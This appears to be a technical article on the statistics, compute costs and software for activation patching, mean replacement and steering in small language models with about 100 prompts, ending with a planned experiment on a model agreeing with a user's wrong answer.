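These figures use the normal distribution, and a t-test would raise the last value for logit differences to about 0.49. Detecting the same effect takes a little under three times as many prompts when 448 heads are tested instead of one. The need for more prompts hardly matters for patching the whole residual stream, where recovery may be close to 1, but many single heads have effects too small to detect with about one hundred prompts.

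The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers two alternatives. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/448, the next with 0.05/447 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It limits the chance of any false positive to the same 5% as Bonferroni and never selects fewer heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads to 5%. If it selects 20 heads, the weakest needs a p-value of only about 0.002. This looser standard seems reasonable when the sweep is only meant to produce candidates for further tests.

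All of these corrections have to cover every site the researcher tested, including those left out of the final graph.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Correcting the threshold doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect. Suppose all 28 layers have a true recovery of 0.30, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.40, because it comes from the layer with the largest positive error. Among 448 heads that have no effect, the highest estimate will average about three standard errors above zero.

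This assumes the errors are independent. A sweep normally uses the same prompts at every site, so the errors are partly shared and the exaggeration is smaller. It is also small when one site clearly beats all the others, because luck then has little influence on the choice.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered rhymes and answers to questions in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and pair of categories, they chose the layer and position where steering had the largest intended effect. If they used the same outputs to make this choice and to calculate the reported success rate, the rate will be somewhat too high.

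The remedy is to choose the site and measure its effect on separate prompts, as Raj did for steering. The researcher uses a discovery half of the prompts to choose the site, steering coefficient, output measure and any filters, then measures the effect once on the confirmation half. Errors in the discovery half can still lead to a poor choice of site, but they no longer inflate its measured effect.

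With 50 prompts in the confirmation half, the smallest detectable change at one site is 0.40 standard deviations. A corrected sweep of 28 layers on all 100 prompts has the same limit, so here the split makes the estimate fairer but doesn't make detection easier. Confirming five heads instead of one raises the limit to about 0.48. If more prompts are easy to write, using all 100 for discovery and another 100 for confirmation is better.

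For each behaviour it steers, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses 128 pairs for training, 32 for choosing the layer and coefficient, and 32 for the final test. Using separate pairs for the choice and the test keeps the comparison fair, but the test set is small. If steering succeeded on 16 of 32 test prompts, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 34% to 66%.

### Stopping early

Checking the results during the experiment and stopping as soon as they look good also raises the false positive rate. With five evenly spaced checks at the 0.05 threshold, the rate is about 14%.

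*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The width of the simplest version depends only on the number of prompts and the possible range of the score. Another version, based on a betting calculation, is narrower when the scores vary little.

Asiaee tested both on sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Restoring all the heads in a set together gave an average recovery of 0.96 to 0.97. The betting version needed 102 to 118 prompts to establish that recovery was at least 0.90, and 357 to 1,545 to establish that it was at least 0.95. The simpler version needed almost 2,000 prompts to establish 0.90 for most sets, and 2,000 were not enough for the two smallest.

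About 100 prompts can support a strong claim about a group of heads that restores nearly all of the behaviour. The method is less suited to single heads with small effects, because Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A head with a true average recovery of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts would then average about 0.08.

### Twenty samples from one prompt are not twenty prompts

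The calculations so far assume independent prompts, but the patching rates in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment come from five prompt pairs with 20 completions each. If the rhymes in one pair are unusually easy for the model, all 20 completions for that pair are more likely to succeed.

With $m$ pairs, $k$ samples per pair and a correlation of $r$ between samples from the same pair, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision is

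$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Ma and Rui therefore treated the pair as the unit for their layer-by-layer results and used a cluster bootstrap. They drew five pairs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, kept all 20 completions from each drawn pair, and calculated the success rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. To compare two conditions, they drew the same pairs for both, which preserves the advantage of pairing.

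A cluster interval can be much wider than a Wilson interval, which treats all completions as independent. For Qwen3-4B, patching every layer at the last word succeeded in 42% of 100 completions, with a Wilson interval of 33 to 52%. Patching only the best layer succeeded in 48%, with a cluster interval of 25 to 72%. The two interventions aren't identical, but the second interval is about 2.5 times as wide, roughly the width expected from 16 independent completions.

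That implies a correlation of about 0.27, so even unlimited completions from the same five pairs would provide less information than 19 independent ones. One completion from each of 100 different pairs would provide as much information as 100 independent completions, with no more sampling.

Even the cluster interval is probably too narrow with five pairs. Five pairs allow only 126 distinct bootstrap resamples, and an ordinary t-interval for their average would be about 1.6 times as wide. The bootstrap also fails when every result is zero. Patching the newline in Gemma-3 4B and 12B never produced the new rhyme at any single layer, so the bootstrap interval was 0 to 0%. A realistic upper limit lies somewhere between the 4% that a Wilson interval gives for 100 independent completions and the 43% it gives for five independent pairs.

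Prompts made from the same template, or paraphrases of the same question, are clusters too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases for this reason. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. It makes sense to keep all the prompts from one template in the same half when splitting prompts for discovery and confirmation.

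### Would another hundred prompts select the same components?

Researchers often use the results of a sweep to identify a circuit, the set of components and connections they consider responsible for a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when the prompts or settings change. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year.

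One study first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt, by replacing the value passing along the connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half the mean. The study then repeated this with a gradient method, which estimates the effects of all connections at once by assuming that the output responds linearly. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

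To see how this affects circuits, they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole gradient-based search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
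|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Not in the average | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, to call a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations meets this threshold.

One hundred prompts can measure individual effects more precisely than these overlaps might suggest. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. Much of the instability comes from using the scores to select a list of connections. Suppose two connections have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard error of 0.05 and independent errors. They will be ranked in the wrong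 order about a quarter of the time, and if the circuit can include only one of them, the wrong order will change which one is included.

There are two other reasons not to read 0.561 as the typical result for a new set of prompts. First, newly generated datasets gave an overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Sampling error alone should make new datasets vary about as much as resampled ones of the same size, so the datasets probably differed in some other way. Second, many of the Llama circuits were inaccurate, and there is little reason to expect an inaccurate circuit to be stable. On the indirect-object task and subject–verb agreement, Llama's resampled circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer on 66 to 80% of prompts, compared with 8 to 11% for GPT-2 small.

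### Settings can matter more than prompts

Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the data fixed. They searched for the later-year circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using mean replacement and summing the scores, which selected 28 connections. When they used values from the corrupted prompt instead of means, and the median instead of the sum, the search selected 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they were about equally accurate, failing to reproduce the model's answer on 19% and 20% of prompts.

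Most of that change came from combining the scores with a median instead of a sum. When Méloux and colleagues kept the sum and only switched from means to corrupted-prompt values, the search selected 16 connections. The reported overlap of 0.571 implies that all 16 were among the original 28. So patching and mean replacement agreed quite well in this case.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined many more settings, using GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The 15,840 combinations differed in search method, replacement value, corruption, output measure, size threshold, prompt version and prompt sample. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which part of the network was mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

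The early layers appeared mainly responsible in 48% of the circuits and the late layers in 44%. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Using the same output measure throughout reduced this to 59.4%, but using the same sample of prompts reduced it only to 73.1%. Someone with 100 prompts might therefore learn more by repeating the analysis with a second output measure than by writing another 100 prompts.

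The 73.2% figure overstates how much the location changes, because the statements also depend on circuit size. Between circuits of equal size, the disagreement about layers alone was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. More than half of the combinations were also excluded because no circuit passed the threshold, and one output measure accounted for 52% of those that remained.

Circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used prompts with common or rare words to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits'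 performance.

In Mahale's study, however, the circuits were also essentially uncorrelated in function. The results probably differ because Mahale changed both the method and the input words, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the input words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping components that recur across repeated searches, as do Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) in *Certified Circuits*. Anani and colleagues repeat the search many times, deleting prompts at random each time, and leave a component undecided unless a large enough share of the runs give the same result for it. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as accurate and had up to 80% fewer connections.

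They also prove that the decisions about the remaining components stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to a certain number of prompts. By their formula, guaranteeing this for up to five changes with a 95% agreement threshold requires deleting each prompt with a probability of 0.9, which leaves only about ten of 100 prompts per run.

A simpler check is to resample the prompts repeatedly, average their patching effects each time, and count how often each head stays among the top ten. This takes no extra model runs if the researcher has saved the effect for every prompt and site.

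### What one hundred prompts give each method

The three interventions use prompts for different purposes.

| Method | What it needs prompts for | What 100 independent prompts or pairs give |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Measuring the effect | An average effect with a standard error of a tenth of the spread between pairs |
| Mean replacement | Estimating the mean and measuring the effect | A mean with a standard error of a tenth of the spread, and effects measured on the same prompts if each mean leaves out the tested prompt |
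| Steering | Building the vector, choosing the layer and coefficient, and measuring the effect | A fairly stable vector, with no prompts left for choosing or testing |

Patching makes the best use of a small sample because it copies real activations and requires no estimates beforehand. Mean replacement is nearly as efficient. Steering needs the most data, especially if the researcher uses separate prompts for each of its three steps.

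The best direct evidence on the stability of steering vectors comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026). Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then built vectors from random subsets, with 25 trials per size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity of these vectors to the reference (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Vectors for behaviours that were harder to steer took more pairs to stabilise.

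These similarities are slightly too high, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to $1/N$ as one of the two sample sets grows. The same holds for the average of $n$ independent pairs. If $v$ is the true average difference and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the individual differences, the expected similarity to $v$ is about

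$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + R/n}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

A similarity of 0.9 to Braun's reference with 100 pairs implies an $R$ of about 31. The similarity to the true direction would then be 0.87 with 100 pairs, 0.79 with 50 and 0.49 with 10.

A researcher can estimate how close a vector is to the true direction by building one vector from each half of the pairs. If the two have a cosine similarity of $c$, the vector from all the pairs has an expected similarity of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ to the true direction. Even if two vectors from 50 pairs each have a similarity of only 0.62, the expected similarity for the full set is about 0.87.

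A vector with a similarity of 0.87 to the true difference can still steer well. Adding it with a coefficient of 1 adds roughly the whole true difference, plus an unrelated vector about 0.56 times as long. The unrelated vector is spread over thousands of dimensions, so it may have little effect on the behaviour, though it can damage the model's other abilities.

The results in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* fit this explanation. Steering Llama 3 8B with vectors from a single example lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 30.7% on average. With two examples the loss was 8.9%, and with five or more there was no average loss. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 60.0% with one example to 8.4% with 89. The steering effect levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples, and 160 worked almost as well as the full training set.

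Sample size also affects the best coefficient. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors from more examples tolerated larger coefficients and steered better, even though the raw difference between the two averages shrank. Random error makes a vector longer, so with an $R$ of 31, a vector from 10 pairs would be about twice as long as the true difference, and one from 100 pairs about 15% longer. A coefficient chosen with 10 pairs may therefore be too small for a vector from 100.

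Choosing where to steer can take more data than building the vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses contrastive pairs to select individual units to steer in Gemma 2 9B. The method's accuracy improved with more pairs, and 300 to 500 pairs were needed to match the results from 1,000.

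## What does each method cost on consumer hardware?

An ordinary desktop or laptop can run all three methods on a model of one or two billion parameters. The running time depends mainly on how many forward passes the experiment needs, and it rises quickly when a sweep covers every head or every position, or when the model generates full answers.

### Counting passes and estimating time

All patches for a pair share its clean and corrupted runs, so the number of forward passes in a sweep of $S$ sites with $P$ prompt pairs is

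$$N = 2P + PS$$

Mean replacement needs the same $PS$ test passes. The means come from unmodified runs on the reference set. If that set is the same 100 pairs, those 200 runs also provide the normal logit differences. Steering uses 200 unmodified runs to build the vectors for all layers, then tests every combination of layer and coefficient.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter and token. For Qwen3-1.7B and a prompt of 30 tokens, that makes

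$$2 \times 1.7\times10^{9} \times 30 \approx 1.0\times10^{11}$$

The times below are calculated from assumed speeds of 40 trillion operations per second for an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from 2022, and 1 trillion for a laptop without a separate graphics card. The first figure is about a quarter of the card's theoretical 16-bit speed, and laptop speeds differ several-fold. The table uses 100 pairs, 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, and leaves out the 200 unmodified runs.

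| Sweep | Test passes | RTX 4090 | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, one position | 100 × 28 = 2,800 | 7 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Every head | 100 × 28 × 16 = 44,800 | 2 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Every layer and position | 100 × 28 × 30 = 84,000 | 4 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Steering, five coefficients | 100 × 28 × 5 = 14,000 | 36 seconds | 24 minutes |

Patching in both directions doubles the pass counts in the first three rows, as does testing mean replacement on both prompts of each pair. Steering controls can need more passes than the sweep. Running 20 random vectors at every setting would add 280,000 passes, compared with 10,000 if they are run only at the chosen layer.

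Longer prompts add the most work to the layer-by-position map, because there are more positions to test and each pass takes longer. Doubling the length to 60 tokens quadruples the work. Similarly, a larger model slows a head sweep because it has more heads to test and each pass takes more operations. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and its head sweep takes about 12 times as many operations as the one in the table, or 24 minutes on the graphics card and 16 hours on the laptop.

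The steering figure applies when one pass is enough to measure the effect, for example through a logit difference. If the model has to write 100 tokens each time, the sweep produces 1.4 million tokens. If each generation step takes 25 milliseconds on the graphics card, the sweep takes about 6 minutes in batches of 100 answers, or almost 10 hours one answer at a time. The laptop would need about 1.7 hours even with batching. Judging the outputs with a second model takes additional time.

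### Measured times are much longer

Published timings suggest that these estimates are lower limits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports timings for attribution patching on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre card built on the same chip design as the RTX 4090. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the separate effect of patching each site, for all sites at once.

| Model | What they timed | Measured time |
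|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One prompt | 0.4 seconds |
| Pythia-410M | One prompt | 0.8 seconds |
| Pythia-2.8B | One prompt | 3.1 seconds |
| GPT-2 small | 100 examples, all 32,491 connections | 1.6 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 examples, all 179,749 connections | 5.9 seconds |

At 3.1 seconds each, 100 prompts in Pythia-2.8B take over five minutes, while the arithmetic above gives less than two seconds for all 100, even with 30 tokens per prompt. The software also makes a large difference. In GPT-2 small, the program that scores connections was about 25 times as fast per prompt as the program in the first row, on the same card.

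Much of the gap probably comes from overhead. A short prompt leaves most of a graphics card idle while the software starts hundreds of small operations one after another. If each pass takes 25 milliseconds regardless of how much arithmetic it involves, a head sweep run one prompt at a time takes 19 minutes instead of 2. The safest way to estimate an experiment's running time is to time ten passes with the real code and scale up to the total number of passes.

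Zhang and Wang report that their experiments on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters took about 25 hours on a single card. That total covers several tasks, methods and models, so it is a better guide to how long a whole study takes than the time for one sweep is.

### Memory

The weights take two bytes of memory per parameter at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. These calculated figures leave out the small overhead of the compressed formats.

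| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 GB | 1.7 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion in all) | 10.2 GB | 5.1 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 GB | 8.2 GB | 4.1 GB |

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it can hold Qwen3-8B at 16 bits with some room to spare. At 32 bits the model needs 33 GB and doesn't fit, so the software's default precision is worth checking.

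Stored activations take less space than one might expect. The residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers per position, so saving it at every layer and position of 100 prompts takes

$$100 \times 30 \times 28 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 344 \text{ MB}$$

Saving the head outputs takes the same amount of memory again. Saving only the final token's residual stream takes about 11 MB. The logits are easy to overlook, but with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, keeping them at all 30 positions takes over 900 MB. The experiment usually needs them only at the last position.

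Gradient methods need extra memory because the backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass. The researcher can reduce this need by processing a few pairs at a time and switching off gradients for the weights, which would otherwise take up as much memory as the weights.

### Does lower precision change the located site?

Quantisation stores each weight as one of a small number of levels (16 at 4 bits). Patching a quantised model is a valid experiment on that model, but it may not locate the behaviour correctly in the original, because quantisation slightly changes the activations at every layer.

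The studies discussed so far don't establish how often quantisation changes which site a method locates. A broad pattern, such as information moving from the landmark to the final token around layer 15, seems likely to survive if the quantised model still answers correctly, but the order of two heads with nearly equal effects could easily change. A researcher can check this directly by running the layer sweep at both precisions on 20 pairs, which takes 560 passes at each precision, and comparing the curves. If the model is too large to load at 16 bits, the researcher can run the check on a smaller model from the same family, though that is weaker evidence.

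All the activations in one experiment should come from the same version of the model. Copying a 16-bit activation into a 4-bit run mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of rounding.

Even at 16 bits, rounding can hide small effects. The common bfloat16 format has so few digits that neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A logit difference calculated from such values can't show a change of 0.05, an effect a single head may have. Doing the final multiplication by the output matrix at 32 bits avoids this particular problem and takes little extra computation. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. Zhang and Wang kept their gradients at 32 bits throughout the calculation.

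Quantisation saves memory more reliably than time. Many programs convert the weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication, so a large batch of prompts may run no faster. Generating one answer at a time can be faster, because most of each step is spent reading the weights from memory.

### Running fewer or shorter passes

Batching means running many prompts through the network at once. With 100 prompts per batch, the head sweep takes 448 large passes instead of 44,800 small ones, which removes most of the overhead. A batch can also hold copies of one prompt, each with a different intervention, so that many sites are tested in one pass.

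A patch at layer 20 can't change the output of layers 1 to 19, so the run can skip them and start from the residual stream saved at layer 20. Over a sweep of all layers, this saves about half the arithmetic. If the patch is at the final token, the earlier positions don't change either, so the software can reuse their stored keys and values and recompute one token instead of 30.

A coarse-to-fine search also saves passes by sweeping the layers before testing any heads. The layer sweep takes 2,800 passes. If recovery changes across five layers, testing their 80 heads takes another 8,000, bringing the total to about a quarter of the full head sweep.

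Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, searched in stages in four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models received a written procedure, such as rules for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that partly contradicted it, such as a recipe with eggs. The first stage found that the conflict usually had its largest effect on the answer within the first few generated tokens. The second replaced the residual stream with its value from a run without the conflict. In Gemma-3-12B, doing this at the chosen generation step moved the preference towards valid answers by 4.96 in log probability, compared with 0.47 when they replaced it across the retrieved text. (Some of this is built into the test, because the state at that step directly determines the next token.)

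The third stage tested the value vectors, which hold the information attention passes on, separately from the attention weights, which set how much is drawn from each position. Replacing the value vectors accounted for 65 to 83% of the effect of replacing attention to the whole prompt, and replacing the weights accounted for 9 to 15%. The search had already narrowed to one generation step, so this stage didn't have to test every part of attention at every position.

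The risk is that the coarse stage discards a layer whose components matter but cancel out, leaving recovery unchanged.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the test passes with a gradient. Let $a$ be the activation at a site in the corrupted run and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make, so $\delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a$. The estimated effect on the logit difference is

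$$\widehat{\Delta\text{LD}} = \delta \cdot \nabla_a \text{LD}$$

The gradient $\nabla_a \text{LD}$ gives the change in the logit difference for a small change in each number of the activation. One backward pass through the network calculates it for every site and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Each pair also needs two forward passes, so 100 pairs take the equivalent of 400 forward passes, compared with 44,800 for patching every head or 84,000 for patching every layer and position. At the assumed speeds, the 400 passes take about one second on the graphics card and 41 seconds on the laptop.

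The same gradient formula can estimate the effects of mean replacement and steering. For mean replacement, $\delta$ is $\mu - a$, and the gradient is taken in the run being tested. For steering, $\delta$ is $\alpha v$. One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of a small steering coefficient at every layer, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the coefficient grows.

The formula assumes that the logit difference changes linearly as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. For example, a full patch might raise the logit difference by 4.5 points, from −4 to +0.5, while the slope at the old value gives an estimate of only 2 points.

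Zhang and Wang found that the size of the error depends strongly on the kind of site. The table gives median errors relative to the true effect for several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Site | Error of the gradient estimate | After a second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neurons after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| MLP neurons before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
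| Whole MLP output (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

The estimate is good for most attention heads, which take many passes to patch one by one. It is poor for the residual stream, but a layer sweep there takes only 2,800 passes on a small model, so the estimate isn't needed.

Errors are larger than the median suggests for the heads with the largest true effects. For the top five, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 15% of the range of true effects for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the indirect-object task and 42% on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, one head known to detect repeated names had the 7th largest true effect, but the gradient estimate ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

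### Correcting the gradient

Most of the error arises in the later layers rather than from the curved activation function inside the patched neuron. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the local curvature made the estimates much worse.

Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

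$$\widehat{\Delta\text{LD}} = \delta \cdot \nabla_a \text{LD} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the activation. It is far too large to store, but a second backward pass can calculate the product $H\delta$ directly. In the example above, if the correction adds 2 points, the estimate rises to 4 and the remaining error is 0.5.

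When $\delta$ is large, one correction can overshoot. The multi-step version splits the change into $K$ smaller steps and recalculates the gradient and the correction at each step. The theoretical limit on the error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. The next table gives the errors for the five largest effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
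| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 42% | 36% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The correction works well on most of the indirect-object tests but does little for factual recall. One likely reason is that the factual prompts were corrupted with a random token, which can change the activations a lot. In a separate test with matched landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, one step reduced the error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

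It's less clear that the correction saves time in a small model. Zhang and Wang describe calculating it for all heads together, in two backward passes per prompt. For head $i$, that gives

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$$

The sum includes interactions with the other heads, which don't arise when only head $i$ is patched. Leaving them out takes a separate calculation for each head, and elsewhere the paper counts two backward passes per head and prompt. An exact patch needs only one forward pass per head and prompt, so it takes less compute and has no approximation error.

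The paper also proposes a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, to decide which sites to correct. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. But calculating the score requires calculating the correction first, so the score can't save that step.

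For a few hundred heads, it is simpler to rank them by gradient and run exact patching on the top 40. With 100 pairs this takes 4,000 passes, or about 10 seconds on the graphics card and 7 minutes on the laptop by the earlier arithmetic. It would also have found the head that the gradient ranked 27th.

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for the remaining sites. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many gradient errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of sites, some with large estimates and some with small ones, and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors are +0.01, +0.03 and +0.08, each unchecked estimate rises by 0.03. Guided-AP uses the rest of the budget for exact patches of the sites with the largest estimates.

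With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. A second version learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79%. By the paper's projection, though, it takes up to a few thousand prompts to save as much compute as learning the errors uses, so this version doesn't suit an experiment with 100 prompts.

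### Choosing software

TransformerLens and nnsight are the two main general-purpose libraries for this kind of work. Both can save an activation, replace it or add a vector to it, so either can run all three methods.

TransformerLens used to rebuild every model in its own code. This gave all models the same layout, but support for new ones arrived late and results could differ slightly from the original model's. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) also measured extra memory use during loading that grew with model size. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a redesign in April. The library now wraps the original model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and supports 48 architectures, including Qwen and Gemma.

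The older loader also rearranged the weights by default, while version 3 does so only if the user asks. The rearrangement doesn't change the model's answers, but it can change the effect of an intervention. In models where each head's output includes a constant, such as Qwen2.5, one step moves that constant out of the head's output. Setting the head to zero then no longer removes the constant, but mean replacement gives the same result either way. Anyone repeating an older zero-replacement experiment should therefore use the original setting.

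When version 3 came out, loading quantised models was still a planned feature, and Larson described support for hybrid architectures as preliminary. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, because most of its layers don't use ordinary attention, so it's worth checking the current compatibility list before choosing that model.

nnsight works with any model written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework for neural networks. The user writes the intervention as ordinary Python code that runs during the forward pass. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, can apply different interventions to different prompts in a batch, calculate gradients at any site and skip parts of the network. Its weakness is that the same component can have a different name in each model family. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, added a layer on top that gives them common names across 16 families. *MURANO* (2026) builds on both to turn whole experiments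 into reusable pipelines.

Steering experiments that generate a lot of text may need faster software. *vLLM-Lens* adds steering and activation saving to vLLM, a program for fast text generation. In a test that generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model while saving activations from one layer, it was 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. Its developers ran the test on the cluster they had used to tune the tool, and the advantage may be smaller for small models on a consumer card. The tool also works only on the residual stream, so it can't patch individual heads. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a similar program, interp-engine, which can read and change activations at 34 kinds of site. In Neuronpedia's own test, it was about 7 times as fast as the Hugging Face software.

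A researcher without suitable hardware can run the experiment remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that runs nnsight code on models it hosts. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser page, built on the same service, for running a single test without writing code. The user drags an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt onto the Colosseum prompt and sees whether the answer changes to "Paris".

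## How can one experiment combine the three methods?

You et al. have already run the patching part of an experiment that combines the three methods, with most of the safeguards it needs. They measured the decision margin $m$, the log probability of asking the expert for help minus that of the most probable answer.

They used separate questions to choose the sites and to test them. To choose the sites, they patched the residual stream of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B at eight layers and three token positions on 128 calibration questions. They then fixed one layer at the number stating the cost and one at the final token, and tested both sites on 512 new questions from a different dataset. They ran the test in the original setting and again with new wording and new costs.

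Each patch had two controls. Replacing an activation with itself checks the code, and a random perturbation of equal size shows how far any disturbance moves the decision. The reported effect subtracts the second from the patch:

$$\text{effect} = (m_{\text{patched}} - m_0) - (m_{\text{random}} - m_0')$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_0'$ are the margins without an intervention, measured in the same batch as the patch and the perturbation.

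The experiment made 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three models, two positions, three changes to the prompt and two settings. Eighteen passed, which required patching in both directions to move the margin as predicted from the calibration questions, after correction for all 72 tests.

Introducing a small cost raised the rate of asking for help by 5.0 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.2 points in SmolLM3-3B. In these two models, patching reproduced this effect at both the number and the final token. Gemma's rate barely changed (−1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero), so patching had little effect to reproduce. When the prompt described the cost as a wait, patching reproduced the effect at the final token in all three models but not at the number, presumably because other words carry that information.

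The results at the final token are weaker evidence about the mechanism because a late state there may already contain the decision, even though You et al. kept that site within the first 90% of the network's depth. The study also didn't use mean replacement or steering, so the following design for Qwen3-1.7B adds both. All its results are invented for illustration.

### Preparing 100 questions

A suitable harmless behaviour is agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Take the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options (A) Mercury and (B) Venus. The prompt ends with "The answer is (", so the next token is the model's answer. Each question has four versions:

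- **User wrong:** the user believes the answer is (B).
- **User right:** the user believes the answer is (A).
- **No opinion:** the user hasn't chosen an answer.
- **Labels swapped:** there is no opinion, and Mercury is now (B).

Each version is one condition with 100 prompts. The user-right prompt is the clean prompt, and the user-wrong prompt is the corrupted prompt. They differ by one token. The measure is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the incorrect letter.

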